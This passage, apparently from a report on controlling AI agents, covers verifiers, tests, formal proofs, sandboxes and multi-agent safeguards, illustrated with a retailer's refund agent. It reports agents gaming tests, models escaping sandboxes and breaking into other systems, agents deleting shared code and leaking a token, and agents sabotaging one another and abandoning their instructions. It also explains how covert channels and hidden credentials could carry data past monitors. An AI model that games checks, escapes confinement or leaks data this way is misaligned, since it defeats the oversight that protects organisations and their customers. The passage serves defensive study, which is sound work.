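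A monitor's performance also depends on the model it uses. Yang and colleagues re-sent recorded requests from Claude Code's checker to a stronger Anthropic model, which refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the checker appeared to miss only one of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10. But in another set of tasks, it blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23 with the original model.

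## Automated verification of results

A verifier is a test, proof checker or reviewer that checks only an agent's finished result against a stated requirement. A monitor follows what the agent does, and some monitors judge each action before it runs. If a retailer's refund agent pays $180 for a torn coat, the verifier checks whether the retailer owed the customer $180, regardless of how many steps the agent took to decide.

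Automated verification suits agents that work alone for long periods, because nobody has to predict or monitor the steps they take. However, a verifier misses any harm that its requirement does not mention. For example, if it checks only that a customer was refunded the right amount, the agent would pass even if it also emailed the customer's address to a stranger.

It also matters whether verification happens before or after an agent's work takes effect. A software team can verify code before releasing it, and if the code fails, the agent can try again. A retailer that verifies refunds each evening finds the wrongful ones only after paying them. The retailer could hold every payment until the checks finish, but then honest customers would have to wait.

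| Method | What someone must specify first | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Format and policy checks | Required fields, allowed values and fixed rules | The result has the right form and breaks none of the rules |
| Tests | Sample inputs and the right output for each | The software handles those inputs correctly |
| Reconciliation | Which independent records must agree, and how closely | The records agree |
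| Review by another model | The requirement, in ordinary language | The model found no reason to object |
| Machine-checked proof | The requirement and the environment, in mathematical form | The requirement holds in every case the specification covers |

The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order depends on the job. For refunds, matching payments to delivery records may well be more reliable than a check by a second model.

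### Format and policy checks

For a refund, software could confirm that the record contains an order number and a reason, that the refund is no larger than the price, and that the carrier delivered the order less than 30 days ago. A payment system can apply the same rules before it pays, but checking the finished records also covers payments made by another route. These checks would not detect a false reason for the refund, such as a claim that an undamaged coat was torn.

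Software teams use static analysis tools in a similar way. These tools check code for known bad patterns without running it, though not every warning they give points to a real flaw. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes in which AI agents reorganised existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of these changes into their projects. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks code quality, though often while removing old ones. Some introduced warnings from Bandit, which checks for security weaknesses, and developers merged them without any visible discussion of security.

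### Tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer someone has specified. The retailer could test its payment software, in an environment isolated from live systems, by requesting a second refund for the same order and checking that the software refuses. A pass shows that the software handles this request correctly, but it may still mishandle others.

Tests stop a lot of bad work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes from five coding agents. Many of the unmerged fixes failed tests or solved only part of the problem.

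Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

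That estimate allows for inconsistency among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some rejections were for poor style, which a company might tolerate, while others were for breaking other code or not solving the problem. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human developer would. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

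Stricter tests expose some of the faulty code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that of 14,446 patches (small code changes) that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a strengthened version. But a test can be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail.

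Automated tests rarely catch some mistakes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Suppose a customer returns one piece of a three-piece set and the retailer's software refunds the price of the whole set. The software doesn't crash, and no test fails unless somebody has written down the rule.

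### Satisfying the test instead of the task

An agent whose goal is to pass a test may do so without completing the task. A coding agent could write a program that gives the right answer only for the tested inputs, or delete a failing test. If the retailer judges its refund agent by the number of repeat complaints, the agent could improve its score by recording each repeat complaint as a new one.

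The 2,682 patches that failed the stricter tests had passed the original ones, but this does not show that any agent tried to game them. Shen and colleagues describe the faulty patches in their own experiment as ordinary work that happened to be wrong. Either way, an organisation relying on the original tests would have accepted the code.

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found Claude's tests no weaker than those people wrote. In two open-source projects, however, developers almost always added the AI-written tests together with the code those tests checked. If an agent writes both and misunderstands the requirement, it can make the same mistake in each, and the faulty code will pass. An organisation can reduce this risk by having someone else write some of the tests, hiding those from the agent and denying it permission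 to change any test.

### Reconciliation against independent records

Reconciliation compares two sets of records that should agree because they describe the same events. Accountants do this with a company's books and its bank statements. Agreement is strong evidence if the two sets come from independent sources.

The retailer could check its refunds against the carrier's delivery records. If the agent paid 500 refunds in one day for parcels that customers reported missing, and the carrier's records show that 30 of those parcels arrived, the retailer may have paid $1,200 that it did not owe, at an average of $40 per refund. Staff have to review only those 30 cases. They still need to check them because a thief may have taken a parcel from a doorstep after delivery.

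Comparing refunds with delivery records catches wrongful refunds only if the agent cannot alter those records. Otherwise, it could hide a wrongful refund by marking the parcel as lost, even without intending to deceive anyone. If it marks a parcel as lost whenever a customer complains, the refund and the delivery record both rest on the customer's word and will always match. The retailer should therefore take the data directly from the carrier and give the agent read-only access.

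The torn coat claim is harder to check because the carrier did deliver the coat. The retailer could ask customers to return damaged goods and match each refund to the warehouse's inspection. That would expose a customer whose coat was never torn, but not one who tore it on purpose. Shipping and inspecting every $40 item might also cost more than the fraud.

### Review by another model

Some requirements are hard to check with fixed rules or by matching records. A second model can judge whether a result meets a requirement stated in ordinary language, such as that a refund be reasonable given the customer's photograph and messages. The reliability of its approval depends on how often it misses real problems.

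Shen and colleagues measured this for code. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites, and that had passed the standard tests. They used stricter tests and the official fixes to class 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but not see the stricter tests, the official fix or any messages from the agent that wrote the patch.

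| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Average cost of a review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting makes the reviews a strong check on patches. Two of them work for Trust My Bot, whose software reviews code in this way, so the conclusion is unfavourable to their employer's product.

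The models may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. Without those 32, the experiment no longer supports the finding that high effort helps.

A weak reviewer can still be worth paying a few cents for. According to Shen and colleagues, about one in six Django patches that pass the standard tests is wrong. If a reviewer accepted 45% of those and rejected 9% of the correct ones, the share of accepted patches that are wrong would fall from about 17% to 9%. The rates for refunds could be quite different, so the retailer would have to measure them on claims it had already investigated.

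### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof covers every case instead of a sample. Someone first writes a specification, which states the requirement in a mathematical language. A person or model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust a model that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this work suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

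Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem.

Fuzz tests feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but they cover only the inputs they try. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into specifications that covered every input up to a set size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker in the Rocq proof system verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library.

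For each entry point, the proof shows that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. It applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real operating system. It does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

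Never crashing is also a modest requirement, since a library that reads dates could meet it while turning every date into 1 January 1970. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a stronger result from the same work, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of these bugs, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

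Many computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux. The proof covers the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

The retailer could use a proof to establish that its payment software always obeys this rule:

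total refunds on an order ≤ amount paid for the order

Tests could show that the software blocks some attempts to break the rule, but a proof would show that no sequence of requests from the agent can break it.

### What a specification leaves out

Payment software that refuses every refund also obeys that rule. The retailer would need a second rule requiring the software to pay the refunds it should. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. Given the numbers 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the proof still passes.

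Vempaty and colleagues also measured how much proofs establish in practice. They reproduced an earlier research system, using Claude Opus 4.7 to solve programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no general statement of what the output should be, so the verifier had mostly checked things like whether the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% referred to a requirement in a separate specification. This understates the share with meaningful requirements, because a program can also state one within its own code.

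Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of the programs with accepted proofs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faults in the tests or in other software could explain some of the failures.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzz testing a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, another proof system. The tests found a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

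Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and its assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the refund agent supports their claim. "Pay only customers who are owed money" is not a mathematical statement. The retailer could replace it with "pay only if the damage field is set to yes", but the rule's reliability would then depend on who fills in that field. If the agent does so after reading the customer's complaint, the software could be proved to follow the rule and still pay for a coat that was never torn.

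### Separation of duties

When one check is not reliable enough, an organisation can add another. Companies have long done this with people through separation of duties, which prevents any one person from both preparing and approving a sensitive transaction. For example, one clerk enters a refund and another releases the money. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, who also risks being caught, and an honest mistake goes through only if both clerks miss it.

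The retailer could divide the work between two agents in the same way, but they would usually be a weaker check than two people. If both run on the same model, they have learned from the same material and may well misjudge the same cases. A message that tricks one into proposing a refund may trick the other into approving it. The approving agent also can't lose its job over a bad approval, as a person could. Giving the agents separate names and credentials would satisfy the formal rule but would not make their judgments any more independent.

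In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that traditional security measures may no longer be enough for agents. One of their concerns is that agents may themselves act against the systems they work in. If a flaw in a model's training caused this, every copy of the model could have the same flaw, whereas one clerk's dishonesty is little evidence that other clerks are dishonest. The experts ranked better permission frameworks for agents third among the most important priorities and formal verification of security properties ninth. The agenda discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

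### When both reviewers miss the same error

The value of another reviewer depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses a share p of errors, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the share of errors that both would miss if their mistakes were independent. The rest comes from their tendency to fail on the same cases. ρ is 0 if they have no such tendency and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

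If each reviewer misses 10% of errors (p = 10%), a single reviewer would let through 100 of 1,000 wrongful refunds, and two independent reviewers would let through 10. If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses (ρ) were 0.5, they would let through 55. If ρ were 1, they would let through 100, the same as one reviewer.

Pairs of weak reviewers do much worse. The best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Two reviewers with that miss rate would both accept about 20% of the wrong patches if their mistakes were independent, and about 33% if the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) were 0.5.

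Some correlation is hard to avoid, even between people, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all false claims come with crude fake photographs, which every reviewer catches, and half come with good forgeries, which each reviewer misses 20% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 10% of false claims. Even if two reviewers judge every forgery independently, both will miss 2% of false claims, twice the 1% (p²) expected if their errors were uncorrelated.

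The retailer could estimate the correlation by giving both reviewers the same past claims, including some it knows to be false, and counting how many false ones both approve. It could then try to make the reviewers less alike, for example by using models from different developers. It could also show the reviewing agent the customer's photograph and order history instead of the paying agent's summary, which might present a customer's lie as fact.

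Adding a different type of check may help more than adding another model as a checker. For example, a persuasive message has no effect on a program that checks refunds against the carrier's records, because the program never reads the message.

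## Sandboxing and reversible work

Monitors and verifiers can miss harmful actions, so organisations also limit what an agent's actions can affect. They can do this with a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent to work in. If a retailer's refund agent has no connection to the live order database, it cannot delete that database. The retailer can also make the agent's work reversible, for example by waiting an hour before paying each refund so that staff can cancel it.

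### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could safely run somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but it might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a program with access only to the data the customer allows can still do harm by giving wrong results, which leave evidence, or by leaking the data, which generally leaves no sign.

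Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program, including one written to leak. Confinement constrains the program while it runs, so the customer would not have to read its code or guess what it might do. The simplest version is total isolation, in which the confined program cannot call any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can carry information. He proposed a looser rule that lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it not to leak.

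He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels include files that another program can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program's owner is supposed to receive, such as a bill for using the program. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

A refund amount is a legitimate channel much like Lampson's bill. An amount from one cent to $200 can take 20,000 values, so it can carry about 14 bits (log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3). A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so an agent under an attacker's influence could encode another customer's number in the amounts of three refunds. Lampson's remedy was to let the caller determine what goes into the channel. For refunds, ordinary code could calculate each amount from the price of the order. The agent would then decide only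 whether to pay, which could still carry one bit per request. The retailer has likelier leaks, such as an email that contains the telephone number.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, a sandbox does not have to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. A sandbox with no network connection blocks every attempt to send data out. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker's text misleads it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The sandbox works the same way in all four cases. It also covers actions nobody anticipated, which matters when an agent chooses its own steps.

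Someone still has to decide what the agent can reach. A sandbox also doesn't stop the agent from producing wrong results. A refund agent in a perfect sandbox could still decide that the retailer owes $180 for an undamaged coat. Lampson saw no general technical solution to this problem except certifying the program.

### Containers, virtual machines and gateways

A sandbox can isolate files, running programs, network connections and credentials. For a single complaint, the retailer might give the agent access only to the files containing the customer's message and photograph. The agent could run programs to examine the photograph but could not see or stop other programs on the same computer. It could connect to the order system but not to the wider internet. The sandbox would contain no passwords or keys for other systems.

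Organisations usually build sandboxes from some combination of containers, virtual machines and restricted network gateways.

| Method | What it separates | What remains shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and network settings | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system | Setting up each container's permissions |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The physical computer and the software that divides it | More memory and usually a slower start |
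| Restricted network gateway | The agent's connections to other systems | Every destination that the gateway permits | Keeping the list of destinations up to date |

A container is light enough that the retailer could start a new one for each of its 2,000 daily complaints and delete it afterwards, so nothing one customer wrote would remain in the files the agent uses for the next. However, all the containers on a computer share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let a program in one container affect the others.

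A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer. A program that takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to get through another layer of software to reach the physical machine. This makes virtual machines a better choice for running code that the agent has written or downloaded. If the refund agent never needs to run such code, the retailer gains less from the extra cost.

A container or virtual machine does not protect the live order system if the agent has an unrestricted connection to it. A gateway can limit the agent to approved systems and to certain requests, such as reading one order. It can also keep credentials out of the sandbox by adding the payment key to a request once it has left the sandbox. The agent could then request a refund without holding the key, although it could still request the wrong refund.

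### Why sandboxes need openings

Anthropic describes sandboxing for Claude Code as "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Bypassing all permission checks requires no maintenance but provides no protection.

Isolation could have prevented some of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database. They could not have done any of this without connections to those systems. But engineers often need an agent to update shared code or work with a database, and a sandbox that removed those connections would prevent that too.

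The refund agent could hardly do its job in total isolation, because it has to receive complaints and photographs, look up orders, check deliveries and request refunds. Suppose the retailer moves a quarter of its parcels to a new carrier but nobody adds the carrier's tracking service to the gateway. If complaints are spread evenly, the agent cannot check deliveries for about 500 requests a day. Staff facing a queue of angry customers might well choose the quickest fix, which is to let the agent connect to any website. Refunds would resume, but the agent could also send the retailer's data anywhere.

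*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict across seven features of an agent's design, including its tools, its memory and its access to sensitive data. More flexibility in any of them lets an agent do more but also gives attackers more to exploit. A simple chatbot has one main route for attack, from the user's message to the model's answer, while an agent that also reads web pages, remembers earlier sessions and runs commands has many. Because this comparison comes from an analysis of agent designs, the retailer cannot use it to work out how much risk one more connection adds.

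Read-only access can also be risky. Text from a website or a customer may contain an attacker's instructions, and a request for a web page sends information to the website. When Anthropic tested its classifier on data leaks, some of the generated attempts hid credentials in web addresses. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting what each connection can send and receive. For the carrier, it could build a small service that accepts only a valid parcel number and returns only a delivery date. Someone has to build and maintain such a service for every connection, which is much of the reason sandboxes are expensive to run.

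### OpenAI's pause and containment rules

OpenAI has faced this choice with models it is still developing. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that models in an internal security test got past their isolation in July 2026. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before deciding whether to resume it. It began to require stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also redesigned its networks so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI reports "great cost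 and delays" to its research, and many runs were still on hold in mid-August.

On 20 September, a research model working on a task that involved searching gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. During the pause, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

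OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) of the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

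When OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models, it barred internet access for that training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new offline environments and their layers of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, use by employees and release to customers.

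During research, a sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and another boundary cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and alerts the security team.

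OpenAI relies heavily on isolation at this point because it does not yet trust alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Models in research may not have finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. OpenAI also concluded from the July incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, so it monitors everything its most advanced models produce during research.

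A model leaves the sandbox when employees start using it for ordinary work. They could not find out how well it handles that work if it stayed in isolation. Outside the sandbox, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before giving the model this access, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Afterwards, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring.

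The rules are new, and OpenAI itself runs the continual tests of the barriers. Testing with the strongest models makes sense because OpenAI has to contain those models, but a later model may find a weakness that they missed. The offline rule would not work for a retailer whose agent has to communicate with customers and payment systems. The retailer could more easily copy the independent layers, for example by restricting connections both in each container and at the gateway.

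### Working on a copy

The refund agent's work eventually has to take effect outside the sandbox. Staging, which means preparing changes away from the live system, gives the retailer a chance to catch mistakes first. The agent works on a copy of the order system, and ordinary code lists the differences between the copy and the original. Staff or automated checks can examine the list before the software applies any changes.

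Staging is especially useful for open-ended work. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to reduce repeat complaints, and the agent marks 900 customers in the copy for refunds of $60 each. Before anyone receives money, a manager can see that the plan would cost $54,000. However, the copy cannot show how customers would respond, and some might complain again because the refund was too small.

The copy also goes out of date. If the agent copies an order at 9:00, the customer cancels it at 9:20, and the agent's change arrives at 9:40, the change may no longer make sense. The software should apply the change only if nobody has altered the live order since 9:00. Otherwise, the agent should start again from the current record.

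A copy that contains real names and addresses needs as much protection as the original, because a leak from either does the same harm. If the agent does not need the real details, the retailer could replace them with invented ones.

### Snapshots and backups

Staging does not catch every mistake, so the retailer also needs a way to repair the live system. A snapshot records the system's state at one moment so that staff can restore it later. If the retailer takes a snapshot every hour, restoring the latest one could erase up to an hour of work. That might include 83 refund decisions, most of them correct, and every order placed since the snapshot. If only a few records are wrong, it is better to reverse just the changes to those records, which requires the retailer to have kept a history of changes.

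Restoring a snapshot can also create new errors. Suppose the agent refunds $180 at 10:15 and staff later restore the order system to its state at 10:00. The customer still has the money, but the order system no longer shows the refund. If the customer complains again, the agent might pay a second time. The retailer would need to check the restored order system against its payment company's records before restarting the agent.

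Snapshots often sit on the same system as the data they protect, so an agent with enough access could delete both. A backup is safer if it is stored separately, under an account the agent cannot use. The backup system should make the copies itself, and nothing the agent can reach should be able to change or delete them before a set date. The retailer also has to keep the copies long enough to notice a problem. If it keeps daily backups for seven days and finds after ten that the agent has been overwriting addresses, every remaining backup contains wrong addresses. Staff should practise restoring the data, since they might otherwise learn that a backup is unusable only when they need it.

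### Holding refunds for an hour

Delayed execution leaves time to cancel an action before it takes effect. The agent decides on a refund, but the payment system waits an hour before sending the money. The agent must not be able to shorten the wait. At the usual rate of 83 requests an hour, about $3,300 in refunds would be waiting at any time.

If a monitor detects a burst of false claims within an hour of the first decision, and staff freeze the queue in time, the retailer loses nothing. Without the hold on refunds, it would have paid some of the claims before the alarm. The hold does not require anyone to read each request, as an approval prompt would, because refunds go through automatically unless someone cancels them.

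A one-hour hold is too short to catch slower fraud. If five false claims from one address arrive over a week and the monitor raises an alarm only at the fifth, the retailer can stop only the last payment. Holding refunds for a day would give the retailer time to compare the claims with the carrier's records, but honest customers would have to wait. The retailer could instead match the delay to the risk, holding a $20 refund for an hour but a $180 refund until the coat reaches the warehouse.

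Other controls have to account for the waiting refunds. The daily cap should treat them as reserved money. The check for duplicate refunds should include them, or a customer who complains again after half an hour could receive two payments.

### Acts that cannot be undone

The retailer can hold emails in the same way, but once the agent has sent one, no snapshot or backup can undo it, and staff can only send a correction. They may be able to recover a wrongful refund or a replacement coat that has already left the warehouse, but only if the customer or someone else cooperates.

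Disclosed data is even harder to deal with. When an agent uploads a login token to the wrong place, as in Anthropic's incident log, engineers can cancel the token and issue a new one. But a customer whose address has reached an abusive former partner may have to move house, and the retailer's backup of the address would not help. Leaks usually leave no sign, as Lampson warned, so the retailer might not know to alert the customer.

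It is safest to keep data like this out of the sandbox. The agent could write a message or order a replacement using only the order number, and ordinary code outside the sandbox could add the customer's address when the email or parcel is ready to send. The agent could then no longer see that five claims came from the same address, so the outside code would need to count the claims from each address and give the agent only the number.

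## Controls for groups of agents

Suppose the retailer divides its refund work among a reading agent, a checking agent and a paying agent. The reading agent reports that a customer says a $180 coat arrived torn. The checking agent confirms that the claim matches an order. The paying agent takes this as confirmation of the damage and pays. Nobody has checked the coat, even though both reports are accurate, every agent has kept to its permissions, and the refund is under the $200 limit.

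Testing each agent separately would probably not reveal this problem, because it lies in how one agent interprets another's report. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) describes five classic failures of human groups, including overuse of a shared resource and leaving the work to others. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own groups of agents, which range from a few agents to thousands.

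Such groups are still unusual in most companies. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in insurance, finance and other industries and found none that deliberately connected agents across several business functions. Customer service systems with more than one agent usually pass the whole case from one agent to the next, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Much of the evidence about larger groups therefore comes from experiments.

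### Instructions passed between agents

An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent writes the sub-agent's instructions. In Claude Code, those instructions appear where the user's message would be, so the classifier that monitors the sub-agent could mistake them for the user's wishes. If a manager asks an agent to look into late deliveries and the agent tells a sub-agent to refund everyone affected, the refunds look fully authorised in the sub-agent's conversation.

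Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the parent agent delegates the task, while the user's original request is still visible, and the classifier can block the handover. It runs again when the sub-agent finishes, because something the sub-agent read may have misled it. This second check covers everything the sub-agent did, but it can only attach a warning to the results, so it would come too late to stop a refund.

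Reid and colleagues recommend giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent and rechecking its authority before every sensitive action, since a manager may have withdrawn permission in the meantime. Stopping a parent should also stop its sub-agents. Otherwise, staff could switch off the parent while sub-agents they don't know about keep paying refunds.

Handovers can also lose information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on the request in ordinary prose, without specifying a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the assistant had to complete a form, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask about them.

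The retailer could add a field to its form for who confirmed the damage, and the payment system could block refunds while that field is empty. This would have stopped the $180 refund, although the field's reliability depends on whoever fills it in.

### False information in shared memory

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, by reading and writing the same files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

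A false note in the retailer's shared memory could do more damage. If one agent wrote that a carrier loses a third of its parcels, other agents might stop checking that carrier's delivery records before paying refunds. Those refunds would make the carrier look even worse.

One remedy is to label each entry with the agent that wrote it, the time it was written and the evidence for it. The label would then have shown that an agent had created the empty file rather than found it. *The CASE Framework* also recommends expiry dates and limits on who may write to shared memory. Labels help only if agents give less weight to unsupported entries, so the retailer could use ordinary code to stop such entries from reaching the paying agent.

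### Competition and conflicting goals

When many agents need the same resource, choices that make sense for each agent can seriously harm the whole group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

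Something similar could happen to the retailer if a carrier's tracking service slowed down and every agent kept retrying. A limit of 30 calls a minute for each agent would still allow 6,000 calls a minute from 200 agents, so the retailer has to count the total calls from all agents, as with shared budgets.

Conflicting goals are harder to manage. In another experiment, run 120 times with each model, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work. With a recent model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement.

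A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. If one of the retailer's agents had to reduce repeat complaints and another had to cut refund costs, they might settle on a compromise that no manager had approved. A manager should decide beforehand which goal takes priority.

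Giving each person a separate agent can create such conflicts. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with everyday tasks in four environments, and in all four the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. The best remedy depended on the task. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while group food orders that had failed went better when agents had to read their messages before ordering. For the retailer, it may be safest not to divide work that one agent can do.

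### Copies of the same model

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. The duplicate names were harmless, but a forged photograph that deceives one copy of the refund agent will probably deceive the others. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

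Groups can also reach worse decisions than a single agent. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Across 400 trials with each model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The retailer should therefore give all the evidence on a claim to whichever agent decides, instead of asking several partly informed agents to vote.

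Some group behaviour doesn't appear in tests of a single agent. *The CASE Framework* cites a study in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents repeatedly played coordination games, which reward players for making matching choices. The populations developed shared conventions, as well as biases that no individual agent had. Refund agents that read each other's decisions might settle on an unwritten rule, such as believing any customer who sends a photograph.

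### How problems grow with group size

A group of n agents contains this many pairs:

n(n − 1)/2

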